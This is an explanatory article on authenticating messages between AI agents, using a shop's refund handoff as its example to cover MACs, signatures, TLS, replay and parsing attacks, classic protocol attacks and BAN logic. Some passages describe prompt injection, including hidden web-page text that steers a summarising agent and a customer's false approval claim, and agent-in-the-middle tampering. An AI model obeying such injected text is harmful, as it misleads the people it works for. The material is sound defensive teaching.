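# Message authentication between AI agents: what it prevents and what it cannot

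## Messages between AI agents and what a man in the middle can do to them

Message authentication is the part of cryptography that lets a receiver check that a message came from the sender it names and that nobody changed it on the way. Banks and web browsers have relied on it for decades, and AI agents have started using it more recently. An agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, reads text, decides what to do next and acts through tools such as a search engine or a payment system. Agents increasingly pass work to one another in written messages, and anyone who can alter those messages can change what the agents do.

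### How agents divide up a task

*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a trip to compare chatbots with agents. A chatbot writes a travel plan, while an agent checks the weather, buys the tickets and books the hotel. The model inside an agent still only reads and writes. The rest is ordinary software, which *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. It includes the tools, the permission checks and the loop that repeatedly calls the model. Cryptographic keys also belong in the harness, because a model can repeat anything in its input, and if it can see a key, someone may be able to get it to reveal the key.

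One agent can do a lot, and *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide from Claude's maker, Anthropic, advises starting with one. Several agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) for the same job. The main benefit of adding agents is that each has its own separate context (the text its model works from), so a worker can read thousands of tokens of order history and send back only the fifty or hundred that matter.

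Agents usually work in a pipeline with an orchestrator at the top. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the orchestrator reads the user's request and writes a brief for each worker, the workers send back proposals, and a merging agent combines them into one action, such as an access grant or a payment schedule. In the pipeline built for the paper's tests, only the orchestrator sees the original request. If the user set a spending limit and the brief leaves it out, the workers and the merging agent have nothing to compare the brief with. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven coding agents and found some form of this delegation in all four from the big model companies (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe) and in several of the others.

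A handoff is a message in which one agent passes a task, a requirement or a result to another. It is mostly prose. In the sample code of Anthropic's guide, a support agent asks a second agent about an order in one line of English, and the code pastes the answer into the support agent's prompt, above the customer's complaint. Bigger jobs get longer briefs, and the programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's advice that these include a goal, the format of the answer, guidance on tools and sources, and limits on what the receiving agent should attempt.

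*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) recounts how earlier multi-agent systems used formal languages such as KQML and FIPA-ACL, in which a program could check a message mechanically. But someone first had to design the vocabulary and get every participant to adopt it. Plain language avoids that work, and Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, add that people can read the messages and step in. They still think it is the wrong choice, because meaning drifts as agents paraphrase one another. Plain language can also be ambiguous. In an example from *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (2024), one party wants a temperature in Fahrenheit, the other has a tool that returns Celsius, and only the model's common sense resolves the mismatch.

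Newer protocols add structure around the prose without replacing it. Google proposed A2A in April 2025 so that agents from different companies can cooperate. Each A2A message is made of parts, and according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, a part may be structured data, a web address, raw bytes or text, which can say anything. A formal refund command has a few fixed fields, so a program can reject a field it does not know, but it has no comparable way to check a sentence. "Skip the usual limit, this customer is a priority" is valid English, and a model will read it along with the rest of the message.

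The example from here on is a shop that runs two agents. Agent A deals with customers, and agent B can issue refunds. A sends B a handoff that says, "Refund 120 dollars on order 81; a manager approved it." The first half is a request, and the second is a claim about something that happened elsewhere. B has no evidence for that claim except A's message.

### Where a message travels and who can get in between

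Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* that a multi-agent system may be a single running program or a set of services spread over a local or public network, and that the protection it needs depends on which. Coding agents are mostly of the first kind. Nine of the systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined in July 2026 use sub-agents, and six of those nine run the sub-agents in the same process as the main agent. A handoff within a single process is a function call that passes text from one part of memory to another.

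When two agents run in the same program and pass messages through its memory, there can be no man in the middle in the usual sense. Anyone who can change the text in memory already controls the program, including both agents and any keys they hold, so a signature would add nothing. The exception is a component meant to handle messages, such as a step in some pipelines that shortens long handoffs, or an agent that passes briefs to others. Chen and colleagues count both among the places where a requirement can be lost or changed.

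Messages are slightly easier to tamper with when the agents run as separate processes on one machine. Hermes, another of the coding agents, lets a swarm of workers coordinate through a shared database. Any other program with permission to write to that database could edit a task before a worker picks it up.

Between companies, the message usually crosses the internet as an HTTP request, the same kind a browser makes. A man in the middle is someone on the route who receives the traffic from each side and passes it on, while both sides believe they are talking directly. That person can read the refund request, change its amount, hold it back, send it twice, deliver it to a different agent or discard it. Security researchers call an attacker who has these powers but none of the agents' keys a network attacker (the formal version is the Dolev-Yao model). *Security Considerations for Multi-agent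 Systems* (2026) lists the agent-in-the-middle attack as a separate threat because it can subvert a whole system without compromising any agent in it. The standard defense is HTTPS, which encrypts web connections. Google's early A2A specification required it for production use. If the software checks the other side's certificate, HTTPS prevents a stranger on the network from reading the traffic or changing it unnoticed, but the stranger can still block or delay it.

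Relays and queues are the harder case. *Leveraging the Learning Curve* (2026) explains that the caller in a direct remote call normally waits for the reply, whereas a message queue stores the message and delivers it later. Queues suit agents for several reasons. *Agent Transfer Protocol* (2026) notes that an agent may be asleep when a message arrives, may move between machines, or may sit behind a firewall that refuses incoming connections, and that traffic between organisations often has to cross several intermediaries. Queues are also used within single organisations. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes one design in which workers claim tasks from a shared queue and another in which a router reads events and decides which agent should get each one.

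Such an intermediary has to be able to read the messages it passes on, or at least is usually set up to. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) bases its threat model on third-party gateways and brokers that legitimately end the encrypted connection, and can therefore read and alter the plain text. A relay of this kind is authorised and may be honest, but its operator, a dishonest employee or anyone who breaks into it is in a better position than a stranger on the network, because HTTPS protects the message only until it reaches the relay. Some designs can prevent the relay from reading messages. The IETF draft *Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM)*, from November 2026, forwards agent messages through routing nodes and offers optional end-to-end encryption between agents.

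### What a hash, a MAC, a signature and TLS each do

The attacker might want to change 120 dollars to 1,200 in a message. People discussing how to prevent that keep mentioning the same few tools, which are easy to confuse.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. The common function SHA-256 turns a text of any length into 32 bytes, and changing one digit of the refund gives a completely different result. But computing a hash requires no secret, so the man in the middle can do it too. If A sends the message with its hash attached, he can change the amount to 1,200, compute the hash of the new text and attach that instead. B checks the hash against the text, finds a match and pays. Lun and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own system, which uses plain hashes. All of its protection comes from sending the message or its hash over several routes and accepting the majority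 version, which assumes that the attacker controls fewer than half of the routes.

A message authentication code, or MAC, fixes this by mixing a secret key that A and B share into the computation. A computes a short tag from the message and the key, then sends the tag with the message. B repeats the computation and checks that the result matches the tag. The attacker can still write 1,200 but cannot produce the matching tag without the key.

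Agents use the same key to make a tag and to check one. If A, B and three other agents all hold the key, a valid tag on a refund request proves only that one of the five made the tag. B also can't use the tag to prove anything to an auditor, because B could have made it.

A digital signature avoids this problem by using a pair of keys. A keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and gives everybody the public key, which can only check them. B and the auditor can both confirm that A's key signed the refund, but neither can forge a signature. Chen and colleagues ran their experiments with a single MAC key and afterwards re-signed the stored messages with key pairs. Every decision to accept or reject a message came out the same, so the MAC had caught changes just as well. The advantage of key pairs is that they let the recipient tell agents apart. B still needs a trustworthy way to learn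 which public key is A's, such as a configuration file or a certificate from an authority that B already trusts.

TLS is the protocol that secures HTTPS connections. At the start of a connection, the two ends agree on fresh secret keys, which they use to encrypt everything they send and to add tags that reveal any change. The server proves its identity with a certificate, but the client normally doesn't. Budzyn and colleagues note that the client stays anonymous at the TLS level and identifies itself some other way, often with a bearer token, a string that works for anyone who holds it, including someone who stole it. They recommend mutual TLS for agents, in which both sides present certificates.

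All of this protects a message only within a single connection. When A's connection ends at a gateway, the gateway holds the refund in plain text and opens a second connection to B, just as well encrypted as the first. B can be certain only that it is talking to the gateway. Chen and colleagues note that mutual TLS ends at each hop, while a signature stays on the message through relays, queues and logs. Authentication is end-to-end when the final receiver checks the message against the original sender's key, whatever lies between them. A MAC can also provide this as long as the relay does not have the key.

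### Attacks that need no interception

A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as text through the same channel, and does not reliably distinguish between them. In prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing text in that material so that the model treats it as an instruction. In a harmless example, a web page with a recipe for lentil soup contains a line in white text on a white background asking any AI that summarises the page to mention a green hat. When a user asks an agent for a summary, the agent includes the hat. Nobody intercepted the page, which arrived over TLS exactly as its owner published it.

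Much of the research on agent security deals with this problem. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2025) reviews 85 papers from 2023 to 2025, about two thirds of which dealt with attacks on the model's input, a category that includes prompt injection. Chen and colleagues test a version closer to office work than the soup example. A worker looks up a company policy, and the tool's answer contains a statement that the requester has revised one of the requirements.

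In the shop, the customer could try this by emailing A that a manager has already approved the refund. If the output of A's model includes this claim as fact, the handoff is wrong before it leaves A, and every later check on its transport will still pass.

Prompt injection and man-in-the-middle attacks can overlap. An attacker positioned on the route between two agents can add a sentence to a handoff to affect the model that reads it. Authentication helps against that attacker, but not against an injection that arrives in an email the agent reads.

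### Four questions about the refund

When B receives a message that appears to come from A, B has four questions to answer about it, and answering one does not answer the others.

1. Did anyone alter the message? The amount may have been 12 dollars when A wrote it, or the order number 18. A valid MAC or signature settles the matter, provided that it covers the whole message. A tag over the order number alone leaves the amount open to anyone on the route.

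2. Who sent it? The name "A" in a sender field is text like any other, and anybody can type it. What identifies A is a key that only A holds. With a shared key the answer is "someone in the group", which may or may not be good enough for a payment.

3. Is it fresh, and did A intend it for B? An attacker can record a genuine refund request on Monday and send it again on Tuesday. This is a replay. The tag is still valid, since not one character has changed, and the customer gets another 120 dollars. Or A addressed the message to a test copy of B that moves no money, and the attacker redirects it to the live one. Lun and colleagues say plainly that integrity alone does not prevent replay, and they put a sequence number and a timestamp inside the bytes that their check covers. The receiver's name can go in there too. B then has to compare these details with its own name, its clock and its record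 of past messages, or they achieve nothing.

4. Should B believe the message and act on it? Suppose A did send it, a minute ago, to B, and nobody touched it. The manager may still never have approved anything. Belief and obedience can also come apart: the approval might be real while A has no authority to order refunds above 100 dollars. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a study of an open-source agent system, warns that trust between agents may rest on cached approvals or past dealings, and that a receiver can misjudge a message's origin, status or authority as a result.

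A key can help with the last question only if the right party holds it. If the manager had signed an approval naming order 81 and the sum, B could check that signature instead of relying on A's account of the approval. Otherwise, B's harness has to look up the approval in the shop's own records.

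## What the theory of authentication proves against a network attacker

Cryptographers can prove answers to three of B's four questions: whether someone altered the refund request, whose key authenticated it, and whether it is fresh and addressed to B. The answers depend only on bytes, keys and B's own records, so B can check them without understanding the message. But a proof needs an exact account of what the attacker can do.

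### The saboteur of 1983

*On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) gives the usual account of the network attacker. It follows up a warning from Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder that a badly designed protocol can fail against an "active" saboteur even if its encryption defeats an eavesdropper. Dolev and Yao's saboteur can obtain any message on the network. He is also a legitimate user with his own keys, so he can start conversations with other users, and they may start conversations with him. An attack that Gavin Lowe published in 1995 depends on the saboteur being a legitimate user, which is easy to forget if one pictures the man in the middle as an outsider.

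Dolev and Yao assume that the saboteur cannot break the cryptography. In their perfect public-key system, nobody can decrypt a message without the private key, nobody can tamper with the directory of public keys, and only the owner knows each private key.

The saboteur can still obtain a secret without breaking the encryption. In the paper's first example, A sends B a secret encrypted with B's public key, along with both their names, unencrypted. B decrypts the secret, encrypts it again with the named sender's public key, and returns it as confirmation. The saboteur intercepts A's message, replaces A's name with his own, and forwards it to B. B follows the protocol and returns the secret encrypted with the saboteur's public key, so the saboteur can decrypt it.

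Moving the sender's name inside the encryption, next to the secret, fixes this, and Dolev and Yao prove that the repaired version is secure whatever the saboteur does. They then show that adding a second layer of encryption around the secret breaks the protocol again. The saboteur records B's reply to A, packages it as the opening message of a new conversation and sends it to A. A removes a layer of encryption that the saboteur could not remove and returns the rest encrypted for him. He repeats the process once more to get the secret.

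They can settle such cases because they treat a message as a string of symbols. Encrypting with a key and decrypting with its partner cancel out, and the saboteur wins if he can find a sequence of operations that cancels an intercepted message down to the secret. For the simplest class of protocols, a protocol is secure exactly when it meets two conditions. Every message must carry at least one layer of the sender's or the receiver's encryption, and nobody preparing a reply may use their own private key without also applying their own public key. The envelope protocol fails the second condition, so B will decrypt messages for anyone who sends them.

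The 1983 paper is about keeping secrets, and its users can do little beyond encrypting, decrypting, and attaching or checking names. What researchers now call the Dolev-Yao model is a later generalisation that also covers authentication. Messages, names and keys are all abstract terms, and the attacker collects terms by a few rules:

- He gets every message that anyone sends, and he starts with all names, all public keys and his own private keys.
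- He can join any two terms into a pair and split any pair into its halves.
- He can encrypt any term with any key he has, but he can decrypt only with the matching key.
- He can put a MAC or a signature on any term he has, provided that he also has the key for it.

He may send anything in his collection to anyone under any name, and he may withhold or duplicate what others send.

Under the theory's rules, the attacker cannot change the amount of the refund. Suppose that A and B share a key that neither ever sends, and that the only message they have tagged is the request for 120 dollars. To make B accept a request for 1,200 dollars, the attacker needs a tag on the new text under that key. The only rule for making tags requires the key, and no rule allows him to extract a key from a tag. Since he starts without the key, he can never get either the key or the tag he needs.

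Real protocols are more complicated, and researchers leave the search to software. Wilson, Asplund and Johansson explain in *AutoTam* (2026) that a proof has to show that the security property holds whatever order the participants act in and however the attacker changes the messages. No program can decide this for every protocol once participants can generate new random values, so the tools use heuristics or limit the search. Researchers have nonetheless used one of these tools, Tamarin, to verify TLS, the EMV standard for bank cards and the key agreement in 5G phones.

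The drawback is that this model treats encryption as either perfect or absent. Prost (2023), in *Introduction à la sécurité informatique*, gives the counterexample of a cipher that adds the key to the message. It reveals nothing if the key is random and the sender uses it only once. But anyone who sees two messages encrypted with the same key can subtract one from the other, which cancels the key and leaves the difference between the two original texts. The symbolic attacker has no rule for subtraction, so a proof would miss this attack.

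### What it takes to forge a tag

Cryptographers therefore also use a second kind of definition, based on actual bits and probabilities. A MAC consists of three algorithms. Key generation picks a random key. Tagging takes the key and a message and returns a tag. Verification takes the key, a message and a tag and returns yes or no. It must return yes for every tag that the tagging algorithm made for that message with that key.

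The definition of security for a MAC is a game. A referee picks a secret key. The attacker may send the referee any messages he likes, and gets back a correct tag for each. He then submits one message with a tag, and wins if the tag passes verification and he never asked for a tag on that message. If no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning, the MAC is existentially unforgeable under chosen-message attack. "Existentially" means that a forgery on any new message counts, even if the message is gibberish.

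The assumption that the attacker can choose the messages suits agents fairly well, because a customer who emails the shop partly decides what A writes to B, and so what A tags with its key. If the customer persuades A to make a false claim, A's tag on that claim is not a forgery under these rules.

Most software that needs a MAC uses HMAC, which Mihir Bellare, Ran Canetti and Hugo Krawczyk designed in 1996. It turns an ordinary hash function H into a MAC:

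$$\mathrm{HMAC}(K,m)=H\big((K'\oplus \mathrm{opad})\,\|\,H((K'\oplus \mathrm{ipad})\,\|\,m)\big)$$

Here K′ is the key K, padded with zeros to the block size of the hash function (64 bytes for SHA-256). The symbol ⊕ is XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The constants ipad and opad are the hexadecimal bytes 36 and 5c, each repeated to fill a block. So HMAC-SHA256 hashes the message with one variant of the key, then hashes the result with another.

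If a tag were just the SHA-256 hash of the key followed by the message, anyone who saw it could extend the message without knowing the key. SHA-256 processes its input block by block and outputs its entire final internal state. An attacker could therefore continue the computation from where A stopped and get a valid tag for A's message followed by some filler bytes and text of his own. This would be particularly bad for a handoff, because a strict parser might reject the filler, but a language model could well read past it to "and refund order 82 as well". HMAC prevents this by applying a second, outer hash, which hides the state the attacker would need.

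The security proof for HMAC assumes that the function inside SHA-256 looks random to anyone without the key. Nobody has proved this assumption, and confidence in it comes from more than two decades of failed attacks.

If the attacker can do no better than guess, his chance of forging an n-bit tag in q attempts is at most q/2ⁿ. With the 256-bit tags HMAC-SHA256 produces, if he sends B a billion guesses a second for a hundred years, or about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ guesses, the chance that B accepts even one is about 3 in 10⁵⁹. Developers sometimes shorten tags to save space, which makes them easier to guess. With 64 bits the same attacker has a 17% chance, and with 32 bits he can try every possible tag in 4.3 seconds. No real B would answer a billion requests a second, and a limit on failed attempts lowers his chance further.

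Guessing the key is different because B never sees the failed attempts. With one genuine message and its tag, the attacker can try keys on his own computers until one reproduces the tag. This is hopeless against a key of 32 random bytes, but it might find a key like "shop-secret-2026" within hours.

For digital signatures the game is the same, except that the attacker gets the public key at the start. The public key determines the private key, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could always work out the private key. Every signature scheme therefore relies on some mathematical problem being too hard to solve in practice. Ed25519, a popular scheme with 64-byte signatures, relies on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms on an elliptic curve. The best known attack on ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁶ steps.

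### Five attacks on one refund

Unforgeability protects exactly the bytes under the tag, so A's developer has to decide what to put there. The sentence about the refund is not enough by itself. A fuller version might look like this, with the tag covering all of it:

```
{
  "from": "shop/agent-A",
  "to": "shop/agent-B/live",
  "session": "c41f",
  "seq": 7,
  "time": "2026-12-04T10:15:00Z",
  "nonce": "9b1e6f40d27a83c5",
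  "text": "Refund 120 dollars on order 81; a manager approved it."
}
```

| Attack | What A puts under the tag | What B checks |
|---|---|---|
| Alter: change 120 to 1,200 | The whole text | The tag matches |
| Replay: send Monday's request again on Tuesday | A nonce and a timestamp | The time is recent and the nonce is new |
| Redirect: deliver a request meant for the test copy to the live B | The receiver's name | The name is B's own |
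| Reorder: swap two requests | A session identifier and a sequence number | The number is the next one in that session |
| Drop or delay | Nothing prevents it | At best, B notices a gap or an old timestamp |

A nonce is a number that the sender uses only once, usually a long random one. It would stop replays without a timestamp, but B would have to remember every nonce forever. If B also rejects messages with timestamps more than five minutes old, it can forget each nonce soon after that, with some allowance for clocks that disagree. B should keep the list on disk, because otherwise a restart erases it and an attacker can replay messages from the last five minutes. B can also do without clocks by sending A a fresh nonce first and accepting only a request that includes it. That adds a round trip, which is awkward if the messages wait in a queue.

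An honest retry can still cause a duplicate refund. If A receives no reply, its harness may resend the request with a new nonce, and B would treat it as a second valid refund request. The request therefore needs another identifier that stays the same across retries, which payment companies call an idempotency key, and B should pay at most once for each key.

When A and B share a MAC key, the receiver's name also lets A reject its own message if an attacker sends it back. Without the name, the tag would be valid for A too.

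Suppose A sends the refund as message 7 and then "Cancel that last refund" as message 8. If the attacker reverses their order, the cancellation arrives when there is nothing to cancel, and the refund then goes through. A receiver that checks sequence numbers holds message 8 until message 7 has arrived. The session identifier matters because A and B may have several conversations at once, each with its own message 7.

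Cryptography cannot prevent an attacker from dropping messages, because B can only check what arrives. An attacker who cannot forge messages can still choose which of A's genuine messages B sees. If message 7 requests a refund and message 8 cancels it, the attacker can deliver 7 and drop 8. Every check then passes, and B pays the refund. B notices the gap only if a later message arrives, which may be too late. A can require signed acknowledgements, but the attacker can drop those too, and A then cannot tell whether its message or the acknowledgement was lost. The attacker can also delay messages. B rejects a message delayed past its time limit, which has the same effect as dropping it, but accepts one with a shorter delay.

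The designer can at least choose what B does when a message doesn't arrive. If B pays a refund only after a second message confirms it, the customer is left waiting for money when that message is dropped, whereas if B pays unless it receives a cancellation, the money is lost when the cancellation is dropped.

### One message, one string of bytes

A tag covers bytes, while the rest of the software works with fields such as the order number and the amount. In the symbolic model, a pair can be split in only one way. Real code has to ensure that the bytes can be split into fields in only one way, and it can fail to do so.

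Suppose A sends the order number and the amount as separate fields but computes the tag over the two values joined together. Order 81 for 120 dollars and order 8 for 1,120 dollars both become 81120. An attacker can therefore move the 1 from the first field to the second, and the original tag still matches.

JSON, the text format in the refund example, causes the opposite problem. Most programs treat a message the same way whether the order number or the amount comes first, and with or without extra spaces, but each variant has a different tag. If a gateway unpacks the message and writes it out again, B may reject a genuine refund. An apparent fix is to make B more lenient by having it unpack the message, rewrite it in a standard order and check the rewritten version.

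Checking the tag on a message rebuilt from parsed fields is safe only if every part of B parses the message in the same way. When a field is repeated, some JSON parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. Suppose A sends an amount of 120 and the attacker inserts an amount of 1,200 before it. If B's checking code keeps the last amount, it rebuilds A's original message and finds the tag valid. If the payment code then parses the raw message and keeps the first amount, B pays 1,200.

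One solution is a canonical form, a set of rules that allows only one way to write each message. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, an internet specification from 2020, sorts the fields, removes optional spaces and specifies how to write numbers. B must also reject messages with repeated fields. The other solution is to never rewrite the message. A sends the exact bytes it signed, and B checks them before parsing them and takes everything it uses from them, including the text it gives its model. This is simpler, and probably the better default unless something along the route has to reformat the message.

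The letter "é" can be one Unicode character or two that look identical on screen, and the canonical JSON rules preserve the difference. A component that converts one form to the other before the tag check will therefore make the check fail. If a component summarises the text after the check, B's model reads something that A never signed.

A proof about abstract terms does not rule out such mistakes in the code. Wilson and colleagues try to narrow the gap between proof and code with a small programming language for protocols. Their tool runs the protocol and generates its Tamarin model from the same source, and they prove that certain properties of the model carry over to the running program. They have done this for WireGuard, a widely used VPN protocol.

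### Needham-Schroeder and Lowe's attack

Leaving a necessary name out of the protected part of a message can open a protocol to attack, and the omission is easy to miss. In the most famous case, 17 years passed before anyone published the attack.

Needham and Schroeder proposed their public-key protocol in 1978 to let two parties prove their identities to each other. Suppose A and B already have each other's correct public keys. The core of the protocol then has three steps:

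1. A invents a nonce and sends it to B together with A's name, encrypted with B's public key.
2. B decrypts this, invents a nonce of its own and sends both nonces to A, encrypted with A's public key.
3. A sends B's nonce back, encrypted with B's public key.

The reasoning seems sound. Only B could have read A's nonce, so when the nonce comes back, A concludes that B is there. B draws the same conclusion about A when its own nonce comes back. Both nonces are new, so an attacker can't reuse a recording of an old session.

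Lowe found that this fails if A ever talks to someone dishonest. Let C be the agent of a courier company that the shop uses. A opens a session with C to ask about a lost parcel, and C uses that session to pose as A to B:

1. A sends C its nonce and its name, encrypted with C's public key, as the protocol requires.
2. C decrypts them, encrypts them again with B's public key and sends them to B under A's name.
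3. B sees a normal opening from A. It replies with A's nonce and its own, encrypted with A's public key.
4. C cannot read the reply, so it passes it on to A unchanged.
5. A finds its own nonce inside and takes the message for C's answer. It sends the other nonce back, encrypted with C's public key.
6. C now knows B's nonce. It encrypts the nonce with B's public key and sends it to B.

B has finished the protocol and believes it is talking to A, but A has never contacted B. If B treats knowledge of the two nonces as proof of identity from then on, C can request refunds in A's name. Nobody broke a cipher or stole a key, and A and B followed the protocol exactly.

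Lowe's repair adds B's name to the two nonces that B sends in step 2 of the original protocol. When C passes that reply on, A finds B's name where it expected C's, and stops. In 1996 Lowe checked a small version of the protocol with a program that searches all possible runs. The program found the attack on the original version and no attack on the repaired one.

Signatures have the same weakness if agents use them carelessly. Suppose A proves its identity by signing whatever random number the other side sends. C can then impersonate A to B by asking B for a number, passing it to A as its own challenge and returning A's signature to B. The remedy is again to sign the intended receiver's name along with the number.

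### Correct keys, secret keys and sound algorithms

All these guarantees depend on the assumptions Dolev and Yao listed. B must have A's real public key. An attacker who can edit the file where B looks it up can put his own key there, and B will accept his signatures as A's. A's private key must also stay secret, because B cannot tell A from someone who has copied that key.

The third assumption is that the algorithms are sound, and AI systems have started to test it. RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, is the clearest case. Its public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes p and q, and a public exponent e. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) sets out what happens if someone manages to factor N. From p and q he computes

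$$\varphi(N)=(p-1)(q-1), \qquad d\equiv e^{-1} \pmod{\varphi(N)}$$

and d is the private exponent. He can then sign anything, even if the victim's software has no bugs at all.

An attacker can sometimes forge an RSA signature without factoring. In bare RSA, the signature on a number m is m raised to the power d, modulo N, so multiplying two signatures gives a valid signature on the product of their numbers. An attacker who can get many numbers of his choice signed may be able to combine the results into a signature that the key's owner never made. Real systems add padding (fixed bytes that fill up the block) before signing, partly to prevent this. In September 2026 a group carried out such a forgery on a 1024-bit key, using 1,380 core-years of computing (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). Schneier, in *New Attack Against RSA*, was unimpressed because the method dates from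 2007 and the attack works only on signatures without padding, which are rare in practice.

Google DeepMind improved on the September forgery on 6 November, in work led by Dj Dvijotham and Abhradeep Thakurta together with the cryptographers Nadia Heninger and Emmanuel Thomé (WATTBA, *DeepMind*, 2026). Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that two AI agents repeated the forgery on the same key in 391 core-years, a figure they reached mostly through better code and organisation. They wrote about 33,500 lines of code, and the computation took 3.2 days. The attack is the chosen-message attack of the definition: the attacker needs about 4 billion signatures on data of his choice and never learns the private key.

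The team also found that a common kind of padding stops helping once the attacker controls at least 65 of the 128 bytes in the block. The team estimates that its new method is about 1,600 times better than the previous one when the attacker controls only a 32-byte hash, but nobody has run it at a realistic size. The attack does not apply if the signing device hashes the message itself.

DeepMind's second result concerns factoring many 1024-bit keys at once. After a shared preparation that takes about as much computation as breaking one key, each further key would take about 30 times less computation than with earlier batch methods. This figure is calculated, and Antipov notes that nobody has implemented the algorithm.

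These 1024-bit RSA keys were already obsolete, and the US standards agency NIST has long disallowed new signatures with them. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) estimates that breaking one would cost about $30 million in rented computing, and that 2048-bit keys are about 10¹¹ times beyond the reach of ordinary computers. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that DeepMind also considers keys of 2048 bits or more secure.

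Neither result affects HMAC-SHA256 or Ed25519. HMAC has no public number to factor, and nobody can multiply two of its tags to get a third. Ed25519 relies on a different mathematical problem, and DeepMind's methods are specific to RSA.

HMAC-SHA256 and Ed25519 may still be vulnerable to attacks found with AI. An Anthropic researcher using the company's Mythos Preview model found an attack that halves the effective key length of HAWK, a candidate for a future signature standard. On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the government has not named the algorithms. The experts in Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge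 calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. So there is no publicly known reason to stop using HMAC-SHA256 or Ed25519, although the announcement is too vague to rule out a weakness in either.

A large quantum computer would threaten Ed25519 much more than HMAC. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* describes results suggesting that such machines could threaten RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which includes Ed25519, sooner than many scientists had predicted. Today's machines are too small. The best known quantum attack on HMAC only speeds up the search for the key, and a random 32-byte key leaves plenty of margin. If Ed25519 is broken, nobody will be able to change a refund that B paid in 2026, but anyone with such a machine could forge old-looking entries for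 the shop's signed records. A shop that wants to rely on those records later should have them timestamped or signed again with a newer algorithm before then.

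## Why a proven sender does not make a message true or safe to obey

With sound algorithms and well-kept keys, B can establish that A sent the refund request a minute ago, that A meant it for B, and that nobody changed it in transit. B still has to decide whether to believe the message and act on it. Most of the theory on how much a signature helps with that decision dates from the 1980s and early 1990s, long before language models wrote the messages.

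### From "A said so" to "it is so"

Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989), in *A Logic of Authentication*, set out a small formal logic for working out what each party to a protocol is entitled to believe. Most people call it BAN logic, after their initials. It treats a message as a statement, X, and the refund needs four of its expressions:

- *P believes X*: P may act as though X is true.
- *P said X*: at some time, P sent a message that included X.
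- *fresh(X)*: nobody sent X in a message before the current run of the protocol.
- *P controls X*: P is an authority on X, and others should trust P about it.

The message-meaning rule covers the signature. If B believes that a public key is A's and sees X signed with the matching private key, B may believe that A said X. The nonce-verification rule adds time: if B also believes that X is fresh, B may believe that A believes X. To get from A's belief to B's own, B needs the jurisdiction rule, which lets B draw the conclusion below the line from the two premises above it:

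$$\frac{B \text{ believes } (A \text{ controls } X) \qquad B \text{ believes } (A \text{ believes } X)}{B \text{ believes } X}$$

Here is the whole derivation for the refund message, with X as its content.

| Line | What B holds | Where B gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K is A's public key | The shop's configuration |
| 2 | X arrived with a valid signature under K | The signature check |
| 3 | A said X | Lines 1 and 2, message-meaning rule |
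| 4 | X is fresh | The nonce and timestamp under the signature |
| 5 | A believes X | Lines 3 and 4, nonce-verification rule |
| 6 | A controls X | Nothing in the message |
| 7 | X | Lines 5 and 6, jurisdiction rule |

No cryptographic check can produce line 6. Somebody at the shop has to decide in advance what A is an authority on. This was usually easy in the protocols that Burrows and colleagues studied, because the typical authority was a server that generated encryption keys. The other parties trusted it to generate good ones because that was its job.

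The refund message is harder because it has two parts, which the logic lets B treat separately. The shop may well let A decide that order 81 deserves 120 dollars, at least up to some limit, in which case B reaches line 7 for the request. But managers, not A, control whether a manager approved the refund, so B stops at line 5 for that part, believing only that A believes a manager approved it. The shop could declare A an authority on what managers have said, but B would then accept every such report, including those that a customer talked A into making.

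Line 5 is also less reliable for agents than for the programs of 1989. The logic assumes that whoever says X believes X, and in the 1990 journal version, Burrows and colleagues say they make no attempt to deal with untrustworthy participants, which excludes Lowe's attack. "Believes" means little more than being ready to act as though something were true, so the word can apply to software without any theory of machine minds. But a language model can write a sentence that contradicts the text in its context. Without the honesty assumption, B can conclude from a fresh signature only that A recently said X.

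### "Says" and "speaks for"

A shop that can verify who sent an order also needs rules about who may order what. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) separates authentication, which determines who said something, from authorization, which determines who is trusted under the access rule to do it. The paper connects the two with a relation called "speaks for", where P speaks for Q if, whenever P says something, we may conclude that Q says it too. Agent A's key speaks for A, so agent B can treat a statement signed with that key as A's statement.

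Suppose the shop's rule is that refunds above 100 dollars need both A and a manager. The theory has a symbol for the two acting jointly, and another for one quoting the other:

$$(A \wedge M)\ \text{says}\ s \;\equiv\; (A\ \text{says}\ s) \wedge (M\ \text{says}\ s)$$

$$(A \mid M)\ \text{says}\ s \;\equiv\; A\ \text{says}\ (M\ \text{says}\ s)$$

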